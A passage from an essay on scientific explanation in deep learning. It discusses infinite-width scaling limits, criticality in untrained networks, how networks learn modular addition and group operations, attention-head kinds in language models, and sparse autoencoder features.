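Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but one can calculate what it would do by tracking how its units' values are distributed. The zeros also come from a calculation. In the kernel limit the hidden units keep their random values, so the network's answer is a random word from the vocabulary, which has 71,291 words in the smaller collection.

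In the second task, the network sees one example of each of five handwritten characters and has to recognise new drawings of them. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The kernel limit scored 41.68 per cent, and a feature-learning network with only eight hidden units scored 64.54 per cent.

For both tasks, Yang and Hu used feature-learning networks with linear activation functions, because computing the infinite limit otherwise takes an enormous amount of computation. These networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments don't test the claim that no network belongs to both classes. They do give good evidence that the difference between the classes matters in practice.

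### Universality classes before training

Untrained networks also fall into classes, depending on the size of their random weights. Suppose we feed two different inputs into a deep network and follow the signals from layer to layer. If the weights are small, the two signals become more and more alike until they are indistinguishable, while large weights make even very similar inputs end up looking unrelated. A critical weight size lies between these two cases.

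Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* that near this size, networks obey scaling laws like those of fluids and magnets, with depth in place of time. Once the two signals are identical, no later layer can separate them. Physicists call this an absorbing state. An epidemic that has died out is another example.

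At the critical size, the difference between the signals shrinks as a power of the depth. For fully connected networks, Tamai and colleagues calculated in the limit of infinite width that both relevant critical exponents are 1, so doubling the depth halves the difference. This puts the networks in the mean-field class, in which each part of a system responds only to the average of the others. As Tamai and colleagues expected, the curves for several response functions coincided after rescaling.

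Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, behave differently. Each unit receives input only from a small patch of nearby units, so a disturbance spreads from place to place. Tamai and colleagues simulated one-dimensional networks with 400 positions and 10 channels (sets of units covering all the positions), and averaged the results over a million runs. When they rescaled the curves with exponents already known from directed percolation (about 0.276 and 1.734), a class named after liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction, the curves for different sizes of weight roughly coincided. Two-dimensional networks matched the two-dimensional version of the class, whose exponents are about 0.58 and 1.29. With these exponents, doubling the depth reduces the difference by only about 10 per cent in one dimension and 27 per cent in two.

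The evidence for convolutional networks is weaker than for fully connected ones. Tamai and colleagues chose the critical weight size that made the curves coincide, and in one dimension the match gets worse just below that size. They plausibly attribute the change of class to the small number of channels, which adds random noise that does not average out at large scales. With infinitely many channels, the noise disappears and convolutional networks return to the mean-field class. But they argue for this explanation by analogy with physical systems and do not prove it.

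These classes concern how signals travel before learning begins. Tamai and colleagues also found that starting at the critical size is not enough for a deep network to perform well after training.

### What does the class explain?

Suppose an engineer trains a very wide network on one task, throws away its last layer and trains a new one for a second task. She finds that the first round of training made no difference. We can explain this by saying that her network is in the kernel regime. Its hidden units still have their original random responses, so they give the new layer no better features than an untrained network would.

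This explanation passes the independence test, because we can work out *r* from the exponents without training anything. It also seems to be a causal explanation. If the engineer changes the exponents so that *r* is zero and repeats the experiment, the first round of training can help, so the exponents are a cause by Woodward's standard. Unlike the layout of Königsberg's bridges, they are also distinct from their effect, since she could choose feature-learning exponents and then prevent feature learning by freezing the hidden layer.

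Suppose a theorist looks for a way to scale these networks so that, in the limit, the output follows the kernel rule plus a correction that depends on the square of the error. Yang and Hu point out that no stable scaling in their family has such a limit, so no intervention on the exponents would help him. He could switch to networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem would still be true of the original networks.

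Much of the proof describes a causal process, as a defender of causal explanation can point out. Training steps push units along a curve that is nearly straight over short distances, which explains why a positive *r* leads to the kernel rule. But the theorist asked about every scaling at once, and there are infinitely many choices of exponents. A single number calculated from the exponents, *r*, determines how a stable, non-trivial network behaves in the limit. The proof therefore plays two of the roles that a kind might have in an explanation. It shows that most differences between scalings do not matter, and it then easily rules out a third class, since *r* is not negative and so must be either zero or positive.

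### Real networks are finite

Real networks have finite width, so their hidden units move even under kernel scaling, by about 1/100 at width 10,000. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues against treating real networks as kernel methods, since even networks that would be kernel methods in the infinite-width limit learn some features at finite width.

A further difficulty is that the exponents describe how to change a network as it gets wider, but a single network has only one width. If its width *n* is 10,000 and its weights to the output are about 1/100, those weights are equal to both 1/√*n* and 100/*n*. So strictly speaking, the class belongs to a recipe for building networks of every width, not to any one network. A soap film may be an instance of an area-minimising surface, at least roughly, but a real network can only be close to a limit. Saying that it is "in the kernel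 regime" means that its hidden units move so little that the kernel rule is a good approximation.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks are close to a limit by training networks of different widths with feature-learning scaling and comparing their behaviour. On a set of five million small images, networks as narrow as 128 were already close to the limit for a whole pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image set, required a width of about 512, and a collection of Wikipedia text required about 4,000. Engineers use such widths in practice, and the language model GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. Wide networks also agreed in their predictions for individual inputs and in what their hidden units had learned.

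The agreement did not last on the harder tasks, where the narrower networks fell behind as training went on. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not make up for the lost width. Vyas and colleagues also had to substitute their widest network for the infinite one. Still, these results suggest that the feature-learning limit is a good model of real networks for at least part of their training. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) adds that, as width increases, networks that learn features strongly approach their limit faster than networks that hardly learn them.

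### A loss function that rescues unstable networks

Most engineers use a standard setup that differs from both of the scalings Yang and Hu contrast. Each unit's starting weights depend on how many inputs it has, and every layer has the same learning rate. According to Yang and Hu, this setup is stable only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*, and it is then in the kernel regime. Yet networks with the standard setup learn features very well.

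Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*. They found that the best learning rate often shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*n*. If a network becomes 100 times wider, Yang and Hu's limit requires a learning rate 100 times smaller, but in practice one about 10 times smaller often works best. Their measurements and calculations provided evidence against two possible explanations that depend on the networks being finite.

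Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function, the formula that measures the network's error. With squared error, an output that is far too large produces an enormous error, which causes an even larger step, and training breaks down. Language models usually use cross-entropy instead, which first turns the outputs into probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so the outputs can grow without limit while training remains stable. When the learning rate shrinks as 1/√*n*, the hidden layers learn features at any width. Haas and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks with the simplest training method, and their experiments with language models and with Adam are consistent with this explanation.

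This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only to stable scalings. Yang and Hu count a scaling as unstable if the outputs blow up, and they set such scalings aside as being of no practical interest. Haas and colleagues found that one of them may describe how people actually train networks. It would be a mistake to use the theorem to explain why a standard network can't learn features, because the stability assumption fails and such a network can learn them.

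*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) gives formulas for the predictions of some infinitely wide feature-learning networks, using a kernel that has adapted to the training data. So the theorem separates feature learning only from fixed kernels. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that we can define features that do change in the kernel regime, because a vast number of tiny changes can add up. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, which uses "features" to mean the values of individual hidden units. But anyone who cites a network's class to explain what it has learned needs to say which definition of "features" they are using.

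Networks that learn features can differ in how useful those features are. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares several scalings in three-layer networks. Under one of them, called integrable parametrisation, the features move well away from their starting values but become less varied as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu recommend a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, which is the only stable one in their family that lets every layer change as much as possible. It also lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it for a much larger one.

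## Networks trained on modular addition: sorting learned algorithms

Two networks that both learn features may still solve the same task in different ways. Researchers have therefore tried to sort networks by the procedure they learn, and have tested rival classifications on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. We can work this out by turning each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The 9 becomes 270 degrees and the 5 becomes 150, which add up to 420 degrees, or a full turn plus 60 degrees. On the clock, 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

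The networks use larger dials, often with a prime number of positions such as 59 or 113. A network receives two numbers and scores every position on the dial, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learn modular addition. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that the network was trained on only 30 per cent of the possible sums but eventually got all the others right. Such networks first memorise their examples and only much later start to get new sums right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

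Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles. It represents a number *a* by the coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the number of positions on the dial and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. To add two angles, the network uses identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

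It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. This is the clock algorithm.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answer. On a dial of 59 with *k* = 1, the right answer's two neighbours score 0.994. With *k* = 17, numbers that differ by one are about 104 degrees apart, so the neighbours score −0.24, but another wrong answer scores close to 1. A network can widen the gap by adding up the scores from several frequencies, because only the right answer scores high on all of them.

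Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account partly by ablation, removing particular frequencies from a network to see what changed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a similar test for addition modulo 31, with random frequencies as a control. Keeping a network's strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping the same number of random ones, and removing the strongest did more damage. This held for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14 in every network.

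An ablation is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so these tests are good evidence that the frequencies help cause the network's answers. They are weaker evidence about how the network combines the frequencies, which it could do in more than one way.

### The pizza

To add angles by the identity above, a network has to multiply one input by another. A transformer can do this with attention, which sets how much weight each input gets. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention to give every input the same weight. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned to add.

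"The Clock and the Pizza" proposed that some networks add two numbers by averaging their positions on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies directly opposite, towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the dial, and every other pair that does so also has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7. Each of the twelve answers has its own line through the centre, and together the lines divide the dial into 24 slices, like a pizza. To find the right line, a network needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

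The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on all twelve lines. In general, the pizza algorithm's score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The right answer therefore scores 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4, whereas the clock always gives it 1. A dial of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. Several circles help here again, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the network with fixed attention got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

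Two measures separated these networks:

| | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares the effects on a score of slightly changing the network's representation of each input number. The two effects should match in a pizza but generally not in a clock. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are.

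Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza network, but we calculate it from the network's scores. Saying "it is a pizza network" to explain why the right answer scores lower for distant numbers than for close ones therefore fails the independence test, unless we have also identified the network as a pizza by examining its internals.

Zhong and colleagues also gradually varied attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. So an engineer can move a network from one class to the other, much as Prescott and colleagues moved neurons with drugs. The list of classes remained open, however, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for whether a network arranges numbers on circles, and they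 left the rest for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split one sum into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour dial from remainders. Dividing 9 and 5 by 3 leaves 0 and 2, so the answer leaves 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, so the answer leaves 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both groups. Groups like these are called cosets.

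A prime number such as 59 does not split up like this, but a unit with frequency 17 still groups the numbers, because it responds most to those that lie close together on its circle. Seven steps of 17 make 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus one, so the nearest neighbours of 0 on this circle are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits every group.

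They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, with five frequencies chosen at random on a dial of 59 numbers, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. For a dial a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew logarithmically with the size of the dial.

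To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four hidden layers. Nearly all units in the first hidden layer responded with a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, whether the network was supposed to be a clock or a pizza. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace the units' responses with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in *a* + *b*. When the dial had 66 positions, exact cosets were possible, and the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

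*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studies the shape that a layer's responses form. Suppose each unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. If the two waves are aligned, the responses to all pairs form a flat disc, which is the pizza's arrangement of midpoints. If the waves are shifted independently, the responses form the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Under these assumptions, the layer cannot produce the circle that the clock requires.

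They then downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in a group of units with the same frequency, so both contained the disc. A design that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them, produced the doughnut. Since the disc is a flattened doughnut, they regard all these networks as one family.

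They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers each unit responded to most. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the results for fixed and ordinary attention differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed from those for the side-by-side design by about 0.2.

This is strong evidence that the "clock" network has a pizza's disc in its first hidden layer, but not that the two networks are the same in every respect. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity, the two attention designs differed by 0.775, which they label a "very strong difference". They are right that neither of the older measures separates every network. But they found a few units in networks with ordinary attention that respond partly to *a* + *b*, as units in a clock would.

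Whether there is one algorithm or two seems to depend on how finely we sort, as in Seifert's example of the acid and the base. The approximate cosets that both networks share explain why a few frequencies are enough for each, but we need the difference between the networks to explain why one's scores fall more steeply with distance. Not everyone has adopted the wider classification. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as a clock.

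*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes some ReLU networks whose input weights form nearly square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth ones. But the shift, or position, of each unit's output wave is still the sum of the shifts of its two input waves. This rule mostly held even in networks trained on so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. Idealised networks built from those networks' shifts got 95.8 per cent right.

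How similar two networks look can also depend on the mathematics we use to compare them. Networks that learn modular *multiplication* seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had numbered the dial for addition. On a dial of 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The second power is 2 and the third is 6, so their product is the fifth power, 5. If we put the numbers in this order, we can multiply them by adding their exponents, and the network turns out to use a few frequencies on a clock.

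### From dials to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must satisfy a few conditions, such as that every element can be undone. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For a dial, the matrices can be rotations. A representation is irreducible if we cannot split it into smaller ones. Mathematicians can prove that a list of irreducible representations is complete. For example, S₅ has seven, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of the sizes must add up to the number of elements in the group, which is 120 for S₅. Since 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, there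 can be no others.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that networks draw on this list. In their account, a network turns both inputs into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the character, is highest for the right answer. The clock is a special case, with one irreducible representation for each frequency.

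Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on S₅ in detail. It seemed to use only two irreducible representations: "sign", which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard", which uses 4×4 matrices. Together, these explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with what the two representations predicted, the error on new examples fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that most of what they had removed was noise.

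*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated this set-up for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. It found that almost every unit takes only a few distinct values, which correspond to cosets.

When five books on a shelf are shuffled twice, book 5 ends up in position 1 if the second shuffle moves it there from wherever the first shuffle put it. A unit can therefore compare the position where the first shuffle puts book 5 with the position from which the second shuffle fills position 1. It adds one number for each, chosen from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 so that the two cancel if the positions match. A nonzero output means that book 5 is not in position 1. Because the unit is a ReLU, a negative total also gives zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of book and position, which together determine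 the final arrangement. Other units track whether the number of swaps is even or odd.

### Can ablation decide between the accounts?

Stander and colleagues also tested their circuit with causal experiments. But the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Suppose a network scores each candidate by how many books that candidate puts in the right place. This number always equals the character of the standard representation plus one. So removing everything from the scores except the sign and standard representations keeps what both accounts need. Chughtai and colleagues' ablation is good evidence that the rest doesn't matter, but it does not show that the network multiplies matrices.

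*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tries to reconcile the accounts with sets of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange among themselves, and tests the result by proof. We can always find a network's accuracy by running it on every pair of elements, which for S₅ means 14,400 pairs. If we understand the network, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work:

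1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the account describes.
2. Prove a minimum for the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Prove a maximum for how far the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones.

If the difference is too small to erase the lead, the real network must also give the right answer. With the combined account, this argument gave a useful guarantee for most of the trained networks. The coset account was harder to turn into such a proof because its description of the units had gaps. This suggests that the coset account leaves out something the networks rely on, though it doesn't show that the account is false.

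This proof concerns one trained network at a time, whereas the proof about soap films lists every junction. Guaranteeing the accuracy of a thousand networks this way would not rule out that the next one works differently.

McCracken and colleagues support the coset account and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. But they have studied only modular addition themselves and rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutation groups, so most kinds of group remain untested.

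### Available solutions and the solution chosen

The list of irreducible representations explains some facts about these networks well. It explains why 29 frequencies give different circles on a dial of 59. Fifty-nine equal steps must lead back to the start, so each step has to be a whole number of fifty-ninths of a turn, and stepping backwards gives the same circle as stepping forwards. The list also explains why two networks with no frequency in common can both add correctly, since the score peaks at the right answer for any frequency on the list.

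But a complete list of representations does not rule out other networks in the way Taylor's theorem rules out other junctions. Any set of numbers with one for each element of a group is a combination of matrix entries from the group's irreducible representations, and this includes the weights of a network that has only memorised its examples. We can therefore describe any such network in these terms, but it is surprising that Chughtai and colleagues' network used so few of them. Its encoding of the inputs could have filled 120 dimensions but filled only 17, which correspond to the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrices and the single entry of the sign representation.

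Individual units can also fall outside the list. In networks much wider than the task requires, McCracken and colleagues occasionally found units whose frequency was half of an odd number, so the wave does not join up with itself after a full turn of the dial.

The list also doesn't explain why a particular training run ended with the frequencies it did. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on the same group with different random starting weights, and the networks learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order. The list was the same for all of them, so it cannot account for these differences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise separates the theorem that the algorithm gives the right answers from the empirical finding that trained networks use it, and notes that we discover which representations a network has selected only afterwards.

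To explain why a unit ends up with one frequency rather than another, we need to know about causes in training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a kind of lottery. At the start, a unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies differ in strength and in how closely each one's waves line up with one another. Strong, well-aligned frequencies grow faster, until one crowds out the rest. If this is right, changing the starting weights could make a different frequency win. The analysis covers the early part of training in a simplified network with small starting weights, where the units hardly affect one another.

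Other work identifies further causes. In the two-layer networks studied in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), representations appear one at a time, in an order that depends on how the researchers encoded the group's elements as inputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* argues that the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can determine which solution a network learns.

We also need to explain why training finds solutions built from a few frequencies at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find such solutions just because they exist. It objects that the lottery analysis describes the weights by frequency from the outset, and tries instead to derive the frequencies from the training data. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training leads to irreducible representations for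 any finite group. If a proof of this kind succeeds, it will explain why networks use solutions from the list, but we will still need the starting weights to explain why one network uses frequency 17 and another does not.

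## Attention heads and features in language models: classifications drawn from observation

No theorem lists the kinds of part that a large language model can contain, so researchers have to learn what the parts do by looking inside trained models and sorting what they find by how it behaves, as Hodgkin sorted nerve fibres. They mostly sort attention heads, which are part of the model's design, and features, which they have to extract from its activity.

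A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current token's list. Pythia 6.9B, a fairly small, freely downloadable model, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. Each head's function develops during training, without anyone assigning it.

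### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" comes up again a page later. At the second "Professor", an induction head gives most of its attention weight to "Okafor", the token that followed "Professor" the first time. This makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" again.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify induction heads using a string of 50 random tokens that appears twice in a row. For each token in the second half, they record how much of a head's attention weight falls on the token that followed the same token in the first half. The average over 1,000 such strings is the head's induction score, which runs from 0 to 1. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of grammar or facts cannot raise the score.

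People usually cite induction heads to explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" may continue with "dry". The explanation passes the independence test because we can measure attention on random tokens without giving the model any task.

The main early evidence came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), which measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew at about the point in training when induction heads appeared. In small models with only attention layers, removing induction heads reduced the advantage, while removing most other heads seemed to increase it.

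Damage can increase a model's measured learning because the measure is how much the context improves its predictions. A model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of the language or from the context. If the damage affects only its general knowledge, the context helps more, so the measure rises even though the model has got worse.

Olsson and colleagues also pointed out that ablation can miss a head's contribution. A later part of the model may rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so if we remove only one, we may wrongly conclude that that head did nothing.

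### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues later found what looked like another source of in-context learning. Some heads produce a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents a task such as "give the opposite". If one adds this vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt follow Todd and colleagues' procedure:

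1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate it.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the average in place of the head's own output, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

This kind is defined by its effects, so explanations that use it may be circular. "The model does the task because it has heads whose output makes it do the task" is close to the candidate's answer about opium. Yin and Steinhardt partly avoid the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing what happens without them on 19 others, where the heads might have turned out not to matter.

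### An ablation that changed the explanation

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They counted the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as members of that kind. In seven models no head belonged to both kinds, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related. In most models, the typical head of either kind scored higher than at least 90 per cent of all heads on the measure for the other kind.

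Ablating a head meant replacing its output with its average over many prompts, so that the output no longer carried information about the current prompt. At first, both induction heads and function-vector heads seemed to play a role. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, and ablating function-vector heads lowered it even more.

They then removed induction heads again but spared any that were among the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. When they instead removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply, and the gap between the two kinds widened in larger models.

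The induction score seemed to explain the models' accuracy partly because heads that score high on it often also score high on another property that matters more. Atomic weight played a similar role in Mendeleev's table because it usually rises with atomic number. Adding neutrons to an atom changes its weight without changing its atomic number. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two scores by choosing which heads to spare from ablation.

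The older measure was how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the 2022 result may well have been right about what it measured. The name "in-context learning" had referred to two different phenomena, and Yin and Steinhardt think this accounts for most of the apparent contradiction.

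| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers identify them | Attention on repeated random tokens | Effect of their output on shuffled prompts |
| Usual position | Early to middle layers | Slightly later layers |
| When they appear in Pythia models | About step 1,000 of 143,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Effect of removal on accuracy at new tasks (over 1 billion parameters) | About the same as for random heads | Large drop |
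| Effect of removal on the 500th token's advantage (over 345 million parameters) | Larger | Smaller |

Finding no effect on accuracy is weaker evidence than finding a large drop, because other heads might have compensated for the missing ones. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20 per cent of a model's heads, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Comparisons with random heads are important because removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same control in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, comparing the effect of ablating the most induction-like 2 per cent of heads in each layer with that of ablating an equal number chosen at random.

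Heads can also change kind. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no changes in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex one.

If so, induction heads are part of the causal history of the model's ability to pick up tasks, as scaffolding is part of the history of a building, even if removing them from the finished model makes little difference. Lewis would count this as explanatory information. Removing induction heads during training could test whether they play this role, and Yin and Steinhardt propose doing so in future work.

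They also consider whether function-vector heads simply combine induction with something else, which would lower their induction scores by spreading out their attention. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to reconcile with this idea.

### Does the sorting of heads contain causal information?

Ross devised her three criteria for charts such as the periodic table. Yin and Steinhardt do not use them, but we can apply them to the sorting of attention heads into induction heads, function-vector heads and other kinds.

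The cause variable is whether the heads of a given kind work normally or have had their outputs replaced. The effect variable is either accuracy on new tasks or the advantage of the 500th token. The ablations show a relation between the two that holds when someone intervenes, which is the third criterion. So the classification contains causal information, but how much depends on the effect being explained. Knowing that a head is an induction head helps explain the 500th token's advantage in a medium-sized model, but it helps very little in explaining accuracy on new tasks in a larger model.

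Without the ablations, the classification would have met only the first two criteria. Researchers would have known only that certain attention patterns appear at about the same time as in-context learning.

The Joliot-Curies changed the kind of atoms, and Prescott and colleagues changed the kind of neurons, but removing a head is a cruder intervention. Training does change a head's kind, turning induction heads into function-vector heads, but it changes the rest of the model at the same time. The ablations show that certain heads are causes. The comparison with random heads gives some reason to think their kind matters too, because removing heads of other kinds does less harm.

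### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model's design fixes the boundaries between its attention heads, but features are harder to separate. A single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so sorting units by what they respond to does not work well. Researchers hope that each meaningful property of the text, which they call a feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activity that may involve many units at once.

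A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for these directions. It approximates the list of numbers *x* that the model holds for a token as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is how active that feature is for this token. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the *f*s from *x*, and its decoder adds up the directions to rebuild *x*. Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original while keeping most of the *f*s at zero. One common design, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest *f*s, perhaps 64 out of 16,384.

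Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "words for nationalities". A label like this fails the independence test as an explanation of why the feature responds to "Norwegian". It might help explain the model's later behavior, such as naming Oslo, but further evidence is needed to show that it does.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong can make the model mistake one thing for another. Reading the texts in which a pattern appears can establish only the first requirement, because testing the other two requires intervening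 on the model.

### Do different runs find the same features?

Chemists in different laboratories find the same elements. If features are natural kinds like elements, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 45 degrees of its partner's. This standard is fairly generous, because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

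Two autoencoders for a layer of Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42 per cent of their features. The figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Features that appeared in more runs tended to have better explanations, but features with clear labels did not always appear again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model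 uses.

### A larger dictionary

An autoencoder's set of features is its dictionary, and researchers choose the size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether small dictionaries are merely incomplete and a large enough one would find every feature. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

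Researchers took features from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information already there. The features in this second group had to replace existing ones, and some resembled several existing features at once.

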